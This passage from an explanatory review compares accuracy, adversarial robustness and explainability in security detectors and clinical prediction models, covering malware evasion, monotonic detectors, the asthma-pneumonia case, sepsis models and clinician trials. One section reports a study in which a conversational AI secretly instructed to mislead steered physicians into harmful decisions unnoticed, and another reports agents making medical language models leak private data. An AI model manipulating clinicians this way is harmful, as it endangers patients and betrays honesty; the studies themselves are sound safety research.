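Accuracy did not consistently predict robustness. On the phishing data, XGBoost was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the random forest but far less robust under Square Attack, which fits the claim that accurate models are fragile. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost was ahead in both accuracy and robustness, though the random forest did slightly better under HopSkipJump. The neural network was the least accurate model on both datasets. Its clean accuracy was 0.857 on phishing, with an RI of 0.610 under FGSM, and 0.774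 on UNSW-NB15, with an RI of 0.692. It was less robust than the random forest on phishing and apparently more robust than both ensembles on UNSW-NB15, although it faced different attacks.

### Why some attacks made models look safe

Testing XGBoost only with ZOO would have given an RI of 0.980 on the phishing data, because small changes to one feature rarely cross a threshold in any of the trees. When Rajhans and Khawarev increased the number of steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's RI on phishing did not change. The random forest's fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820, because averaging many trees gives a smoother score. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, XGBoost's RI was on average 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack on every dataset.

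A poor setting similarly weakened PGD, which should do at least as much damage as FGSM but did less. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so at larger budgets the attack left most of its allowance unused. With steps of 0.05, the network's RI on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.761 to 0.679, below the 0.713 that FGSM gave in the same comparison. A buyer given a vendor's robustness figure should therefore ask which attacks the vendor tried and with what settings.

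### Explanations that move when the label does not

Security teams use SHAP values to decide why an alert fired and what to do about it. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) measures how quickly these values drift as the attack grows:

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

D(ε) is the average absolute change in a feature's SHAP value at budget ε. If D(ε) grows steadily with the budget, ESI is 0.5. If D(ε) reaches its maximum at the smallest budget tested, ESI is about 0.06 on the study's grid of ten budgets. XGBoost's ESI of 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 is therefore about as low as it could be.

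ZOO hardly changed XGBoost's labels but did change its explanations. This can happen because SHAP values measure each feature's contribution to the score, and those contributions can change without moving the total across the cut-off that decides the label. Suppose an XGBoost model blocks pages that score above 0 and gives a phishing page 3.0, with 2.0 from the length of the address and 1.0 from the number of dashes. A small manipulation pushes feature values across thresholds in a few trees, and the contributions become 1.2 and 1.6. The page now scores 2.8 and is still blocked, but an analyst would see the dashes as the main reason.

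Under ZOO, XGBoost had a lower ESI than the random forest on all four datasets. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that boosting may be responsible, because it adds up many small corrections while a random forest averages its trees, but they did not test this. Under Square Attack, the random forest had the higher ESI on phishing (0.230 against 0.117) and UNSW-NB15, the two were level on NF-ToN-IoT, and XGBoost had the higher ESI on HIKARI-2021.

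That reversal shows why ESI is a poor way to compare models. It divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so a model whose explanations change a lot but gradually scores better than one whose explanations change slightly but all at once. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the random forest's. This comparison is also unreliable, because the study measured XGBoost's values in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. A small change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much, so the units alone could explain much of the difference.

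An unstable explanation matters less if someone can check the decision in another way. Spring and colleagues argue that explanation is less important when a result can be tested immediately. For example, an analyst can run a quarantined file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see what it does. When no quick test exists, they recommend the standard used for human experts, whose reasons must be clear enough for a layperson and open to audit by other experts. They also advise buyers to require the vendor, by contract, to explain unexpected results. This requirement is closer to accountability than a SHAP plot because it makes the vendor responsible for giving an explanation.

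### What adversarial training changed

Tree ensembles have no gradients, so Rajhans and Khawarev hardened them by adding examples that Square Attack had manipulated, equal to 25% of the training data, and training again. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This almost matched the ordinary random forest, at 0.769. (These baselines differ slightly from the main results.)

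The other gains were smaller. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's RI rose from 0.184 to 0.340 while its clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but at the largest budget it still classified only 7% of cases correctly. The random forest for phishing became slightly less robust, with its RI falling from 0.769 to 0.720, perhaps because the training examples were too heavily manipulated for a model that already resisted moderate attacks. The tests mostly used the same kind of attack as the training, which makes the models look more robust than they are. However, XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also improved under ZOO and HopSkipJump, by 0.045 and 0.081, so its gains were not limited to one attack method.

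The researchers' February 2026 paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, introduced RI and tested only the neural network. Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy on phishing from 0.91 to 0.89 and raised its RI under FGSM from 0.61 to 0.71. The result on UNSW-NB15 needs caution, because the adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an RI of 0.92 under PGD, which means the manipulation was helping it classify. This can happen because the attack uses the true label to choose its direction, and a network trained on such examples can learn to infer the label from the manipulation. The February and July papers also report different clean accuracies for the same network design and describe the phishing data differently (30 features in February and 48 in July), so their figures should not be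 combined.

The July study has other limits. It changed each feature independently, which can produce impossible records, such as traffic whose byte count does not fit its packet count. It also counted harmless cases that the attack made look malicious, although few attackers want that. The attack tests used 300 cases, or 120 for HopSkipJump, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Accuracy near 100% on two of the datasets may result from features that reveal the label, as the researchers acknowledge. The study includes no interpretable model, so it cannot show whether one would be more or less robust than XGBoost.

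### Detectors built to resist evasion

An older way to harden a detector is to spread its weights evenly across features. Suppose a linear detector scores a malicious app 3 points above the cut-off, and the feature that lowers the score most has a weight of −1. An attacker who adds three such features reaches the cut-off. If no weight can exceed 0.1 in size, the attacker needs at least 30. Sec-SVM, a linear detector for Android malware from the late 2010s, works this way. The model stays easy to read, but the method only makes evasion more laborious, and adding harmless code to an app takes very little effort.

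A monotonic detector's score can never fall when a feature is added or increases, so additions no longer help an attacker. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), a study mostly by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, applied this idea to logs of program behaviour. A program cannot make itself look safer by adding harmless activity to its log. The drawback is that the detector can no longer use harmless features as evidence that a program is safe. Another 2018 study, by Íncer Romeo and colleagues, found that monotonicity reduced the detection rate by about 13%.

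Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that the guarantee holds when the attacker's edits cannot lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. They also proved that any detector robust to a given set of edits is equivalent to a monotonic one on suitably transformed features. They then tested each detector with eight black-box attacks on 200 Windows malware samples. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features, and "resisted" is the share of samples that no attack got past the detector.

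| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees, adversarial training | 0.976 | About 95% |
| EMBER, minus features the attacks lowered | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
| 40 features that are hard to lower | Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| 40 features that are hard to lower | Monotonic boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% |

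The monotonic model gained nothing on the full EMBER feature set because an attacker can lower some of those features. For example, EMBER records the share of each byte value, which falls when someone adds other bytes. Choosing better features improved robustness more than restricting the model did, and reduced AUC much less. However, only the monotonic model with the 40 features has a guarantee. The random forests resisted the attacks in the test, but a new attack might still succeed.

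Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost of the guarantee in November 2026. Their detector, MalSets, calculates

score = b + Σ wⱼ · max φⱼ(s), with every wⱼ at least 0

Here s is a feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, and a neural network turns each feature into 200 numbers φⱼ(s). For each j, the detector keeps the largest value across the app's features. Adding a feature can never lower that maximum, so it cannot lower the score. The network takes the text of each feature as input, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained.

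The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 new labels, and tested it from July 2022 to December 2024. About 10% of the apps were malicious. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew the model and could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The last column gives the F1 score when the attacker alters every malicious app and the altered apps can enter the monthly training.

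| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that evades | F1, all malware altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Evenly weighted linear (Sec-SVM) | 26.9% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Monotonic linear | 23.6% | 0% | 23.6% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| MalSets without the monotonic restriction | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
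| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Weighting features evenly lowered F1 by 3.6 points and stopped almost no attacks. The monotonic linear model is readable and cannot be evaded by adding features to an app, but it detects malware poorly. MalSets is far more complex and loses less detection performance, which fits Papernot and colleagues' argument that a richer class of models can improve both accuracy and resilience. It also keeps some transparency, because at most 200 features set the maxima for any one app, and deleting all the others would leave the score unchanged. An analyst could read the list of those features but could not interpret the neural network that produced their values.

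The unrestricted version recovered well once its training data included altered apps. Its F1 score was 9.7 points higher than MalSets' when there was no attack and only 1.7 points lower when attackers altered all their apps. It was 8.1 points lower against a more persistent attacker, who kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent for labelling. Which version is better therefore depends on how many attackers adapt and how persistent they are.

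The 0% evasion figures cover only attacks that add features. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or disguises features, which Herzog and colleagues acknowledge is feasible on Android. In the PDF study, unrestricted attacks on feature lists defeated the monotonic classifiers every time by deleting the malicious part, but the classifiers caught every resulting file that was still malicious. That experiment did not settle the harder case, in which an attacker disguises a feature while keeping the behaviour.

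### What real attackers do

Few attackers seem to need the optimisation methods that researchers use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined how attackers get past machine-learning systems in practice and concluded that they use simple tactics. Its evidence includes the 100 evasive phishing pages described earlier. *Against All Odds* (2020), by the winners of a contest to defend malware detectors, similarly found that attacks often exploit simple weak spots. Some evasion techniques do not target the learned model.

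Simple methods of evading detectors have worked for a long time. More than twenty years ago, researchers got spam past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Herzog and colleagues recount that later researchers evaded Google Chrome's phishing classifier by adding harmless content, and lowered a PDF detector's typical score for malicious files from nearly 100% to about 33%.

Someone choosing a detector therefore can't rely much on attackers being unsophisticated. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, the crudest attacker inserted code from harmless apps at random, knew nothing about the features or the score, and stopped when the detector classified the app as harmless. This attacker got an average of 62% of detected malware past the non-monotonic detectors, compared with 96% for the attacker who knew everything about the model. The random attacker was allowed up to 100 insertions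 and did not have to keep the app realistic, so the success rate in practice may be lower. The test needs no gradients or other access to the model's internals, so a buyer could run a version of it on any detector before signing a contract.

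## The three properties in clinical prediction and diagnosis

Hospitals have less need than security teams to test their models against persistent attackers, because patients want a correct diagnosis and rarely gain from misleading the model. Clinical models more often fail because they are used in a new hospital or with new equipment, or because they learned a misleading pattern from old records.

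Some people still have a motive to attack medical models, usually money. A clinic that earns more for sicker patients could add diagnoses to its records, and a clinic that wants approval for an operation could alter the scan it sends to an insurer. These attacks would target the insurer's model more often than a model that raises alerts on the ward. Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020) report in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* that researchers have demonstrated attacks on medical models.

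Qayyum and colleagues also report that, without any attack, models that predict death and length of stay performed worse on later records than on records from their training period. Developers often miss such failures because they test a model only where they built it. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 511 machine-learning conference papers from 2017 to 2019. Only 23% of the papers on health care used data from more than one institution, and only 21% shared their analysis code.

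### What pneumonia models learned about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

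Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

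The records showed how likely patients were to die with the care they received, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know the risk without that care. A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care and a model that used the asthma pattern would have scored better. The predictions would have become wrong only when the hospital acted on them and changed who received intensive care.

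The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them. In the logistic regression, by contrast, anyone could find the negative weight on asthma and change it.

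Caruana and colleagues later reused one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They trained a GAM with one curve for each of the 46 features and maps for ten pairs of features. They also trained a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using data on 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The table gives the AUC of each model.

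| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GAM with pairwise interactions matched or beat both black-box models. The old neural networks are not in the table, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they probably performed about as well as the GAM.

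Asthma lowered the predicted risk in the GAM as well. An expert can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The curves also revealed two suspicious patterns that the readable rules from the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, perhaps because people with these conditions receive care earlier. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of this work, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern.

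Other curves reflected how staff kept records. Risk was lower for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, apparently because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. At a hospital that ordered the test less often, the model would underestimate the risk for some sick patients.

A SHAP plot of a modern black-box model might also show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Repairing the model would be harder, because it may combine asthma with many other features and has no single term to delete. If the developers retrained the model without asthma, it could still partly infer asthma from wheezing, which is also in the records.

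A readable curve helps only if the reader knows enough to question it. Any doctor would doubt that asthma protects people from pneumonia. But the curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess at the causes, such as changes in health insurance at retirement. Their model for returns to hospital has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check. They suggest showing a doctor the terms that matter most for each patient. That display explains one prediction well but could leave a flaw unnoticed until it affects a patient.

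### A heart-rhythm model where the black box won

Some common drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of each heartbeat in which the lower chambers contract and recover. A very long interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, Simon, Trinkley and colleagues (2022) used the records of 35,639 hospital patients in Colorado with orders for at least one of 39 such drugs. The models predicted whether a patient's QT interval, corrected for heart rate, would exceed 500 milliseconds.

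The black box was a six-layer neural network that used 10,424 diagnoses and medications. For the interpretable model, the researchers had a program sort patients into four groups with similar diagnoses. A clinician then looked for a theme in each group:

- critical illness, such as kidney failure and sepsis
- heart disease and related conditions
- injuries and intoxication
- milder complaints, such as nausea and headache

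A logistic regression predicted the risk from the patient's group and the number of high-risk drugs.

The neural network had an AUC of 0.776 on the test patients, compared with 0.636 for the cluster model. (The study's abstract gives 0.78 and 0.65.) The models each flagged about a third of the patients as high risk but disagreed about 29% of all patients, so the choice of model would have changed who received extra monitoring. The network initially overestimated the risk, but after the researchers rescaled its probabilities, the two models were about equally well calibrated.

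The difference in AUC is large, but interpretability explains only part of it. The cluster model used two facts about each patient, while the network could use thousands. An additive model with the network's predictors might have recovered much of the difference, as in the pneumonia study, but Simon and colleagues did not test one.

The records also contained misleading patterns like the one for asthma. Ondansetron, a nausea drug that can lengthen the QT interval, appeared to lower the risk. Doctors often order it to be taken only as needed, so some patients with an order may never have taken it. Potassium and magnesium supplements were among the drugs most strongly associated with a long interval, probably because doctors give them to prevent or treat the problem. The neural network may have relied on such clues, much as the first Epic model relied on antibiotic orders.

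A larger comparison also favoured the black box. *From Molecules to Machines*, a review of research on QT prolongation, describes a study of more than 300,000 heart recordings in which XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.701 for a simple clinical risk score. A second score reached 0.770 in a group of mostly hospital inpatients. But XGBoost could also use measurements from the recordings, so the models again differed in more than readability. According to the review, nobody had yet reported that predictions from such models change what doctors prescribe or improve patients' health.

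The value of the extra accuracy depends on how doctors use the prediction. In *Demystifying the Black Box*, Moss, Corsar and colleagues (2022) discuss the choice between accuracy and interpretability for intensive-care patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They think clinicians are unlikely to fully trust a survival prediction they cannot understand, however accurate it is. If clinicians combine the output with other information, accuracy may matter more than interpretability. A QT warning fits this second case because a doctor can check it with an electrocardiogram.

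### When a sepsis model moves to another hospital

A simple model can transfer poorly between hospitals, even though it has less capacity to learn the peculiarities of one of them. The first Epic sepsis model, which used the same fixed weights everywhere, is an example. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Earlier research on admitted patients, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

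The average of 0.65 is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital. The review's heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The AUC of Epic's model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital fell much less, from the 0.73 that Epic had reported to 0.70 across five outside studies, although three of the five had a significant risk of bias.

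Version 2 trains on each hospital's own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes, so it hardly has to transfer between hospitals. Its better results are therefore not evidence that complex models transfer better. To separate the effect of complexity from that of local training, researchers would have to compare version 2 with a logistic regression also retrained at each hospital.

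There is little direct evidence on whether simpler models transfer better. The TabPFN-3.5 tests on unseen groups, described earlier, included no interpretable model. A hospital therefore has to test any candidate model on its own patients, in each department where staff will use it. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study of 35,076 emergency department visits in which version 2 reached an AUC of 0.90. The AUC was slightly lower in their own study, which also included ward patients. Wong and colleagues recommend local testing and ways to silence alerts that would otherwise overwhelm staff.

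### Networks that recognise the scanner

A model can also fail in a new setting because it has learned to identify the equipment, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. If a hospital scans most of its sick patients on one scanner and most of its healthy volunteers on another, the model can predict the disease by identifying the scanner.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied the problem in photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of light into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue gives off. They found that four machines of the same model differed in noise, laser energy and damaged sensors. After they corrected the visible faults in images of patients, a network could still identify which machine had taken an image, with an AUC of 1.0. When the network could use every wavelength of light,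 it reached an AUC of 0.98 from a patch three millimetres wide, about 1% of the image.

Next they trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They varied how closely the disease was linked to the machine used in the training images. A moderate link could mean, for example, that three quarters of one machine's patients had the disease but only a quarter of the other's. A network trained with a moderate link did well on test images with the same link or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. A network trained without any link performed about equally well on all the test sets. When the machine predicted the disease perfectly in training, the network classified images only by which machine was used.

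A random split into training and test images would have hidden the problem, because both sets would contain the same link between machine and diagnosis. Developers can find the problem by checking error rates for sick and healthy people separately on each machine, and reduce it by scanning both groups on every machine.

Saliency maps also helped reveal the shortcut. As it became stronger, the maps highlighted the area above the skin and an arc of machine noise instead of the tissue in the centre. Bender and colleagues could interpret this because they already knew what each machine's noise looked like and could compare networks with and without the shortcut. A doctor who sees one map for one patient has neither that knowledge nor a second network for comparison.

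### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

Hospitals often leave the final decision to a clinician. This gives patients and courts someone to hold responsible, but it protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the model is wrong.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two trials that tested this. In the first, a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians from 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without help. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Radiologists rated some saliency maps highly in the study described earlier, but those ratings are therefore weak evidence that such maps prevent mistakes.

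The second trial, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, involved 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases. Half could consult accurate AI suggestions throughout, while for the other half, three of the suggestions contained planted errors. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test whose results the physicians had never seen. Physicians with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much it helped.

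The order in which clinicians see information also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of explanations written by language models. Physicians generally resisted errors better than laypeople because they used the explanations to check their own thinking. But they deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when an explanation came first. A hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before they see the model's.

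Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to a model. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with an AI system. If so, making them personally liable could discourage them from overruling a model, even though they are kept in charge so that they can overrule it.

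### Physicians advised by a model told to mislead

These trials used errors that were fixed in advance, but a conversational model can answer objections and adapt its arguments. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicians resist such a model when it tries to mislead them.

The study recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in intensive care for brain and nerve conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one telling it to steer the physician towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct or harmful.

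| Result | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |
| Share of decisions that were harmful | 2% | 49% |
| Share of decisions that were correct | 83% | 25% |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions the model was meant to influence. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

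The difference of 47 percentage points is between the physicians' performance with the misleading model and with an unusually good assistant, whose instructions pointed to the correct options. It does not measure how much worse the physicians did with the misleading model than they would have done alone. They also worked on recorded cases, so there was no patient whose reaction to treatment could have revealed a mistake. But the physicians were specialists working in their own field, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the results.

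An attacker would need control of the model's instructions, for example as an insider or by breaking into the vendor's systems, but would not have to alter patient data or retrain the model. An accuracy test before purchase would offer little protection, since the same model gave good advice under the other instructions. The hospital would also have to control who can change the instructions and keep checking the advice the model gives in use.

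The experiment also shows the limits of holding the physician accountable. A court can still hold the physician responsible for a harmful decision, but most of these physicians had not noticed the manipulation and so could not have explained what went wrong. Explaining it requires access to the instructions and a record of the conversation, which in practice only the hospital or the vendor would have.

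### Safety tests of medical language models

Language models can also give unsafe answers without hostile instructions from their operator. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a test that Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia and other researchers published in *Communications Medicine*. Its 1,000 expert-checked questions cover fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. Some test whether a model reveals confidential information, copes with a misspelling in a patient's record or challenges a false statement from the user.

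The researchers tested 16 models, including some made for medicine. The models consistently did better on conventional tests of medical knowledge than on MedGuard. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and scored higher on average than the four models they were compared with, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Instructions that emphasised safe behaviour brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

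The models were weakest on fairness between races. The researchers wrote versions of the same case that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and asked the models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. An unchanged prediction is not always right, particularly for sex, because men and women with otherwise identical records can have different risks of death. Even so, a hospital would struggle to justify to a patient a risk estimate that changed with their recorded race if nobody could give a medical reason for the change.

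*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes another test, in which AI agents automatically altered medical questions to find failures in 15 language models. Before the changes, the median model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. After the changes, the models got 94% of their previously correct answers wrong, which would leave a model that started at 80% with about 5%.

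The gap resembles the one between clean and robust accuracy in image models, and it needs the same caution. The agents were looking for changes that cause errors, so the 94% is not the error rate a doctor would see with ordinary questions. Leading models also failed more than 70% of the time under the same kind of test on HealthBench, which uses realistic health questions with open-ended answers instead of exam questions. The agents also got models to leak private information in 86% of the scenarios designed to test privacy.

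## How analysts, clinicians, patients and regulators weigh the properties

Most people affected by a prediction model, such as patients given a sepsis score or employees whose email is filtered, have no part in choosing it. Researchers have asked the public, patients and clinicians what they would choose, and the results seem to conflict. In two British citizens' juries, about nine in ten people preferred a medical system that was very accurate but gave no explanation. In a Danish survey, respondents gave explanation four times as much weight as performance. The conflict comes partly from the options the researchers offered.

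### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury brings ordinary people together to hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote on it. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two five-day juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers selected 18 people for each jury to resemble the English population. The juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

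The jurors compared three systems. System A, an expert system, was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B, a random forest, matched the human expert and showed which variables mattered but not how. System C, a deep learning model, was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Situation | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
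|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors reasoned that an explanation of a wrong diagnosis is of little use, and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis. One group said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation could help people do better next time, and they worried more about biased data. Questions about who would answer for a wrong decision came up only in the medical cases.

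The organisers picked accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. The jurors therefore weighed a drop from better than an expert to worse than one, which is much larger than the 0.02 of AUC that an interpretable model might lose on typical tabular data. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that no trade-off exists when a simple model performs as well.

The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. The other cases had recruiters and criminal justice experts, but nobody the systems would assess. The 36 jurors also deliberated in only two groups. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B.

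Many jurors who chose the black box still wanted explanations. Thirteen said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation of a kidney decision, and at least ten of them must have voted for the black box, system C. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) stresses this ambivalence and argues that the same juries could have produced different findings with other measures and forms of explanation.

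### Surveys and choice experiments

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same ambivalence in seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and UK. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important it was for systems with accuracies from 60% to 90% to be explainable. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy. People thus valued explanations even from accurate systems, as long as they did not have to give anything up for them.

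Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, had participants move a slider between a system that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not accurate at all. On average, participants favoured accuracy in both studies, though only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The preference grew slightly when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. People also cared most about explanations in these conditions when they did not have to give up accuracy to get them. Nussberger and colleagues warn that their definition of accuracy, in terms of making fewer mistakes, may have made it more attractive.

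The Danish result comes from a choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between invented products and the researchers work out how much each feature contributed. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, gave 1,027 adults 12 choices each between three hospital AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. A statistical model then assigned a value to each level of each feature. If two systems differ in total value by d, the standard form of this model predicts that a person picks the better one with probability

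1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The last column of the table applies this formula to two systems that differ in only one feature, for a person with average preferences.

| Feature | Worst and best level | Weight | Would pick the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | The system; the physician | 46.8% | 98% |
| Explanation | None; as good as a physician's | 27.3% | 87% |
| Test for discrimination | Untested; tested | 14.8% | 77% |
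| Performance | Equal to a physician; significantly better | 6.6% | 64% |

The other two features, the type of decision and the severity of the disease, had very little weight.

Performance has a low weight partly because every system offered was at least as good as a physician. A feature's weight depends on the distance between its best and worst levels, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system that performed worse than a physician would probably have raised the weight of performance. The weights therefore do not show that Danes would accept a less accurate doctor in return for an explanation.

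This doesn't fully explain the difference from the juries. The closest Danish equivalent of system B performs as well as a physician and gives a poorer explanation than a physician would. The values for those two levels add up to −0.589. The equivalent of system C, which performs significantly better and gives no explanation, comes to −0.569. These values imply an almost even split, whereas the jurors preferred C to B by 31 to 5 for stroke and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The jurors had heard evidence for days about specific, life-threatening situations. The Danes read a short introduction, which mentioned that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly, and judged performance from phrases such as "somewhat better".

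Later studies do not agree on one ranking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments, including the Danish one. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications. Performance mattered most in clinical uses, while usability features were more prominent in decision support, the category closest to a sepsis alert. The caution about weights applies to each of these experiments. In a dermatology survey described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%, and those with experience of AI favoured explainability more strongly.

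The word "AI" may affect how patients judge a model. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* compared a doctor working alone, a doctor with a conventional risk calculator and a doctor with AI. Patients trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least, but they preferred decisions made with the calculator. A hospital could describe the first Epic sepsis model, a logistic regression, as either a risk calculator or AI, and the same patients might react differently to each description.

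All these choices are hypothetical. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, which repeated the Danish survey in Singapore, adds that people may simplify such complicated choices, for example by looking at only one or two features.

### What clinicians want from an explanation

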